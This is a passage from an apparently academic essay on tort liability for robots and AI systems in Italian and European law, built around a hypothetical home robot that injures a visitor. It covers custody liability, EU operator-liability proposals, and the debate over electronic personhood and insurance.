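An artificial arm that reads signals from a man's nerves might close on his neighbour's wrist and break it. If he meant to do it, he is liable for his own act like anyone else. If he was reaching for a glass and the arm misread the signal, it behaved more like a thing that moved by itself, and the neighbour could try to claim under Article 2051.

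However, custody seems to require a keeper and something separate to keep, so people do not have custody of their own hands. Stradella describes the case of Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colour and has an implanted device that lets him recognise colours. In 2004 the British authorities refused to renew his passport because he was wearing the device in his photograph. He argued that he had become a cyborg and that the device was part of his body, and the authorities accepted this. If the same reasoning applied to liability, the man with the arm would have no "thing" in his custody, and his neighbour would have to prove that the man was careless.

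A passport photograph is a weak precedent for this, because the officials had to decide what Harbisson looks like and a court has to decide who should pay for a broken wrist. Treating the wearer as the arm's custodian also has some merit, since the neighbour cannot see inside the arm and the wearer at least knows how it usually behaves. If he can take it off, switch it off or have it serviced, he controls some of its risks much as Anna does. If it is an implant that only a surgeon can remove, he has hardly any of that control. It is probably better to ask what the wearer could have done about the risk than whether the device belongs to his body.

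Anna could do without her tea-carrying robot while Bruno visits, but a man who needs a prosthetic arm, even a removable one, can hardly leave it at home whenever he meets people. Strict liability would make him pay for a risk he runs to live an ordinary life. According to CORDIS, RoboLaw's proposed special rules for healthcare robots also covered prostheses.

Liability based on custody does not help if the arm injures its wearer, because he would be both keeper and victim and would be claiming against himself. He would have to sue the maker or the clinic, either for a defect or on the French theory that someone else was the keeper of the arm's structure.

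### European proposals for operators

The custody rule helps Bruno only because Anna's flat is in Italy. German law has no equivalent, as Procida Mirabelli di Lauro points out, so if Anna lived in Munich, Bruno would ordinarily have to prove that she was careless. European institutions have tried several times since 2019 to write a common rule for people who operate AI systems.

An expert group advising the European Commission made the first proposal in November 2019. It recommended strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology, at least where the machine works outside private places and could typically cause serious harm. The experts distinguished a frontend operator, who decides to use the system, from a backend operator, who continuously shapes its features and supports it. Whichever of them had more control over the risk would be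 strictly liable. This fills a gap in the animal analogy, because horses have no backend operator. In the home-robot case, Anna is the frontend operator and the company sending the updates is the backend operator, and the company seems to have more control. But the accident happened in a private flat, so strict liability might not have applied.

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a draft. Operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and a limit of two million euros for death or injury. Operators of other systems could avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed every update. Blaming the machine's autonomy would not be a defence. Parliament also declared, as Ruffolo notes, that liability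 rules that worked well did not need a complete revision. Under this draft, if Anna's robot was not on the high-risk list and she had looked after it properly, she would not have had to pay, and Bruno would have been worse off than under Article 2051.

The Commission took a more modest approach in September 2022, when it proposed an AI liability directive. Cursi observes that the proposal kept fault-based liability and mainly made proof easier for the victim. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Against a private user like Anna, that presumption would have applied only if she had interfered with how the robot operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when she was required and able to. Member States could have kept rules more favourable to victims,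 so Bruno would still have relied on liability for custody. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

The European Parliament's study of July 2025 returned to strict liability, with a single operator liable for each high-risk system. Victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. But the choice of operator would matter more, because a frail person using a care robot would be a much worse choice than the company that runs its software.

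None of these proposals has become law. Gallese reports in *Suggestions for a Revision of the European Smart Robot Liability Regime* that attempts to harmonise European tort law beyond product liability have repeatedly failed. Bruno's claim against Anna therefore still depends on which country she lives in.

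## The robot as an agent, and proposals to change the law

The rules most useful to Bruno treat Anna's robot as a thing. Santosuosso's chart also allows for a robot to be a non-human agent. Lawyers use the word "agent" in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse in discussions of robots.

### Three meanings of "agent"

*Autonomous Systems*, the slides from Santosuosso and Bottalico's Munich talk, uses "agent" in a broad sense that includes anything able to act. Anna's robot is an agent in this sense, but that does not settle who owes Bruno his 20,000 euros, since a dog can also act and is not liable for the damage it causes.

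In contract law, an agent makes contracts for someone else, the principal. According to CORDIS, the RoboLaw researchers thought it could be useful for care robots to buy food, medicine or bus tickets. But in every country they studied, a robot that does the shopping is a "mere tool" of some human being, so a person whose robot orders tea has bought the tea.

Italian law could not easily treat the robot as a true representative, because Article 1389 of the Civil Code requires a representative to be capable of understanding and intending. A human representative who exceeded his authority by ordering 400 boxes of tea that Anna never wanted would owe the seller damages, but a robot that did the same would have nothing to pay with. The rules on representation do not apply to Bruno's injury, which has nothing to do with a contract.

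The third kind of agent is a worker. Article 2049 makes employers liable for the unlawful acts of their domestic staff and employees in the course of their work. If Anna had employed a human carer who rushed round the corner with the tea and knocked Bruno down, Anna would have to pay, even if she could prove that she had chosen and supervised the carer well. It would be odd for Bruno to lose this protection because Anna had replaced the carer with a machine. The European Commission's expert group made a similar point in 2019, recommending that people who use autonomous technology in place of a human helper be liable as they would be for the helper.

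Article 2049 presupposes an unlawful act by the worker, normally a careless one, but a robot cannot be careless in the ordinary sense. The experts suggested first comparing the robot with a human helper, then with other available machines once those do better than people. A careful carer would not take a blind corner at speed, so Anna would probably be liable on this test. If the robot had been moving slowly and Bruno had stepped backwards into it, she probably would not be. The comparison gains Bruno little in Italy, because the custody rule there does not depend on whether the robot behaved badly. He might gain more in Germany, though an employer there can avoid liability by proving careful selection and supervision.

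A human carer would also be personally liable to Bruno, and Anna could try to recover some of the money from the carer. The robot has no wages or savings, so treating it as an employee gives Bruno only a claim against the employer.

### Legal status in the early European proposals

In their 2012 abstract, Santosuosso and colleagues refer to a robot's "level of subjectivity", which suggests that legal status can come in degrees. A legislature could, for instance, let a robot hold money for paying victims and give it no other right. Santosuosso and colleagues raise the question but do not choose a level. Victims could also be compensated without changing the robot's legal status. In 2010, Huttunen and others proposed covering intelligent machines with financial instruments, of which insurance is the most familiar for this purpose.

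Christophe Leroux and Roberto Labruto, two of Santosuosso's co-authors on the conference paper, edited the euRobotics group's suggestion for a green paper. According to Corselli, the group first discussed how to define robots and then the legal problems, especially civil liability. The group also drew connections with other technical industries to give legislators further reason to change the law where necessary. It described its text as a preamble to firmer proposals, which it expected from RoboLaw.

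RoboLaw's guidelines followed in 2014. The researchers started from the position that robots are not legal subjects and that existing rules already give some answer in every case. They asked whether those answers, given how hard it can be to prove a claim, protected victims well enough without stopping innovation. Corselli reports three general options.

One proposal was to limit producers' liability. The researchers pointed to the immunity that gun makers have for what people do with their guns, and to the immunity of web providers. They reasoned that a robot can also have many uses that its producer cannot predict or warn about. The comparison with guns seems weak for Anna's robot. A gun goes off because somebody fires it, whereas Anna never aimed the robot at Bruno, and the danger came from what the maker had allowed it to learn. Immunity would make more sense for a company that sells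 only the hardware, for which strangers write the software. In the home-robot case, it would leave Bruno with only his claim against Anna.

Another option was to impose stricter liability on owners because they benefit from the technology. The guidelines mention the advantages of introducing robots into the owner's "organization", a term that fits a hospital or a warehouse. Anna benefits too, but she has no customers to pass the cost on to. In Italy, she already faces nearly strict liability as the robot's keeper.

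The remaining option was to give robots legal personality. The researchers accepted that the owner could still answer for an unpredictable robot, much as people answer for animals or children. But they considered "electronic personhood" plausible for robots and software agents that have some autonomy and interact with people. Someone would have to register each robot and give it assets to pay compensation. According to CORDIS, registration would be fairly simple to extend to robots, but enabling them to own property would be harder, and somebody would have to represent them in court. Corselli also expects legal personality to lead to a chain of further problems.

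### From action to information

Santosuosso continued to work on the idea of a non-human agent in a 2014 essay, "If the agent is not necessarily a human being". Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, cites the essay for the view that a robot can be an agent in legal transactions even though it is a product.

The Munich talk came next. Its slides are dated 20 June, without a year. Santosuosso and Bottalico cite works from 2015 and do not mention the European Parliament's much-discussed resolution of February 2017, so they probably spoke in 2015 or 2016. Of the two, 2016 is a little more likely, because 20 June was a Monday that year and a Saturday in 2015. The chapter *Autonomous Systems and the Law* (2017) shares the talk's subtitle, "Why Intelligence Matters".

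Santosuosso and Bottalico use an account of autonomy from Sartor and Omicini, in which a system's internal architecture has three parts. Teleonomy is direction towards a purpose. Adaptiveness is the ability to take in information from the environment and change internally to respond better. Teleology is the ability to represent the environment and the system's goals, and to find suitable means to reach those goals.

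Anna's robot is highly independent because nobody steers it. It serves a purpose, bringing the tea, and it is adaptive because it learned to hurry. If it also plans its route on a map of the flat, it has some teleology. Its independence explains why Anna could not stop it in time, and its adaptiveness explains why, when it hit Bruno, it no longer behaved as it had when the maker sold it.

Before its operator pushes the button, the targeting system that Santosuosso and Bottalico contrast with a landmine distinguishes many possible inputs, works out which circumstances most probably hold, and proposes the action most likely to succeed. This makes it harder to say whether a human is still in the loop. An operator who has two seconds to decide and no other source of information is formally in control, but may be doing little more than approving the machine's proposal. It would be unfair to put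 all the blame on such an operator just for pushing the button.

This may be why the slides end by shifting attention from action to the ability to process information. Santosuosso and Bottalico quote the American legal scholar Ryan Calo, who holds that merely providing information does not count as acting, and so does not make a technology a robot. They answer with the philosophical theory of speech acts, which holds that people do things with words, as when they make a promise. They concede that this is not the same as physical action, but deny that words are by definition different in kind from actions. A broad concept of autonomous systems can therefore include software that only advises people. They add that the law need not apply the same rules to everything the concept includes.

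Suppose Anna's robot had never touched Bruno but had told him that the dark hallway was clear, and he had fallen over a chair. On Calo's view, the robot did not act when it told him this. Santosuosso and Bottalico have this sort of harm in mind when they ask who is responsible for wrong indications in healthcare. European product law is cautious about imposing liability for it. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing bad health advice was not a defective product, and the preamble to the 2024 product liability directive states that information is not a product. But the robot's statement came from software, which is a product. If the robot's job includes guiding people around the flat, it is probably better to treat the false statement as a malfunction than as bad information.

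In their talk, Santosuosso and Bottalico also discuss when to legislate. They describe a European move towards "anticipatory governance", in which society decides beforehand what it wants from a technology and what it fears. They find this reasonable at first sight, but they ask how it fits with economic growth and global competition, whether it puts pressure on scientists that threatens the freedom of research, and what happens when science takes a path nobody foresaw.

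The last doubt seems most serious for electronic personality, because a legislature would be designing a legal status for machines whose abilities and uses it could only guess at. It is less serious for general liability rules, since Article 2051 works tolerably well for a tea-carrying robot even though its drafters did not foresee that use in 1942.

### Who would pay for an electronic person

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, made electronic personality famous. Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can count as simple tools, and that traditional rules would not identify who should pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions. It also stated that the 1985 product directive could cover only manufacturing defects.

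This last statement is much too narrow, since the directive also covers unsafe designs and missing warnings. The claim about traditional rules is too strong as well. Italy's custody rule identifies Anna as the responsible party regardless of who decided what, so the gap in the law, though real, was smaller than Parliament supposed.

Parliament asked the Commission to study several remedies. Producers or owners might have to insure certain kinds of robot, and a fund could compensate victims where there was no insurance. People who paid into a fund, or insured the robot jointly, might have limited liability in return. A registration number would let anyone who dealt with a robot look up its fund and who had contributed to it. Parliament's last suggestion was that "in the long run" the most sophisticated robots might become electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause.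 For the time being, it considered that responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

By then, Bensoussan had been arguing for some years that progress in robotics requires a separate legal category for robots. In his view, a robot cannot have the legal status of a human being, but it should not count as a thing or an animal either. Even if he is right, creating that category would not in itself provide money to pay damages.

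A more practical argument for electronic personality is that Bruno would have one obvious defendant, with assets recorded in a public register. He would not have to work out whether the maker, the software supplier, the care service or Anna was to blame, and those parties would know in advance how much they could lose. A company can own property and owe damages without a body or a conscience, so letting a robot do the same would not be absurd.

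But a company gets its money from investors and customers, while Anna's robot earns nothing, so someone else has to fund it. Either Anna pays directly, or the maker pays and probably raises the price. Suppose the law required 15,000 euros for each robot, and Bruno has lost 20,000. If the robot's status shields Anna and the maker, he goes without the last 5,000. Otherwise he has to sue them for the rest, which brings back all the questions the status was supposed to avoid.

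Separate funds are also wasteful. Suppose one of 1,000 care robots causes an accident like Bruno's each year, with a loss of 20,000 euros. Giving each robot a fund of 15,000 euros would tie up 15 million euros and still not pay the victim in full. With insurance, the owners could cover the loss by each paying 20 euros a year, plus the insurer's costs.

A supporter of electronic personality could reply that the robot could hold an insurance policy instead of cash. This is a better design, but Anna or the maker would pay the premium, and either could buy the same policy in their own name. Cars have number plates and compulsory insurance, and in the European Union the victim of a road accident can claim directly from the insurer, all without the car being a legal person. Parliament noted that car insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of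 everyone in the chain who might be responsible. That is a good reason to write the policy differently, but not to name the robot as the policyholder.

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, drew a similar conclusion in reply to a European consultation. It rejected legal personality for robots, at least for the next 10 to 15 years, and proposed using principles from motor and aviation accidents to separate insurance protection from liability. In the home-robot case, an insurer could pay Bruno first and dispute liability with the maker afterwards.

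RoboLaw had considered a more radical separation for driverless cars, based on Swedish traffic insurance. As Corselli explains, potential victims buy the insurance themselves under such a scheme, so they are paid quickly without having to win a lawsuit. However, they bear the cost of the insurance, and liability no longer gives anyone a reason to make the machine safer. The scheme suits traffic better than care robots, because many people injured on the road have a car of their own to insure, while Bruno may have no robot and no reason to buy cover before visiting Anna.

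Insurance will not help if nobody has bought it, or if the robot's owner has disappeared. Parliament's compensation fund would cover both cases, again without making the robot a person.

### Whether a narrow status could still be useful

Reaction to Parliament's idea was quick and mostly hostile. Pizzetti recounts that in May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the Union's institutions, opposed any legal status for robots because of an "unacceptable risk of moral hazard". The worry is that makers and owners will take less care to prevent losses if the robot is liable for them. The objection is serious wherever the status limits the liability of makers and owners.

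UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science objected in September that a machine should not be called a person unless it has qualities such as free will, self-consciousness and moral agency. Applied to legal status, this argument would also rule out limited companies, which are legal persons but have none of these qualities.

The Commission's expert group concluded in 2019 that people or existing legal persons could generally be held responsible for the risks of even fully autonomous technology. Where they could not, the group preferred new duties for individuals to a new kind of legal person. Parliament changed its mind in October 2020, declaring that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo complains that the 2017 resolution made the debate ideological.

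Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects*, try to return the debate to practical questions. They distinguish an ontological argument, that robots deserve legal status because of what they are, from a functional one, that giving them legal status would have useful consequences. They find no ontological reason at present to treat robots as legal subjects, but they think a limited legal personality could be justified for a particular class of machines if that were the best way to protect human interests. They therefore criticise Parliament's 2020 text for seeming to rule this out altogether.

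The two arguments lead to different kinds of status. If a robot is a subject because of its nature, it may also have a claim to rights that protect its own interests, but no such rights follow if the law makes it a subject merely to keep certain assets separate, as with a company. Anna's robot looks like a poor candidate even on the functional argument, because it has no assets to separate. A software agent that trades for many clients and keeps a share of the proceeds might be a better one.

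Pizzetti proposes a category between persons and things, which he calls "legal agentivity". The most advanced systems would remain products, but the law would recognise their autonomy in transactions. Bertolini and Episcopo argue that no such category can exist, because an entity either can hold rights or cannot. Their disagreement with Pizzetti may be smaller than it sounds, since they accept that the law can treat the same entity as a subject in one relation and an object in another.

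One of Pizzetti's historical examples shows the limits of his proposal. Roman law generally treated slaves as things, yet a slave could make legally effective payments from a limited fund, the *peculium*. That fund is an obvious model for a robot's assets, but it was mainly for business dealings. When a slave injured someone, the master had to pay or hand the slave over to the victim. The model therefore suits a robot that makes purchases much better than one that injures people.

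Governments outside the Union have occasionally appeared to go further. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, which Pizzetti regards as largely symbolic. In September 2025 Albania gave an AI system called Diella a ministerial role, but the prime minister kept full political and legal responsibility for it.

Pizzetti finds that within the Union, both the 2024 AI Act and Italy's 2025 law on artificial intelligence treat AI systems as products and give them no legal standing of their own. The single operator proposed in the European Parliament's 2025 study would not be the machine, and Bruno could sue only people or companies under the 2024 product liability directive.
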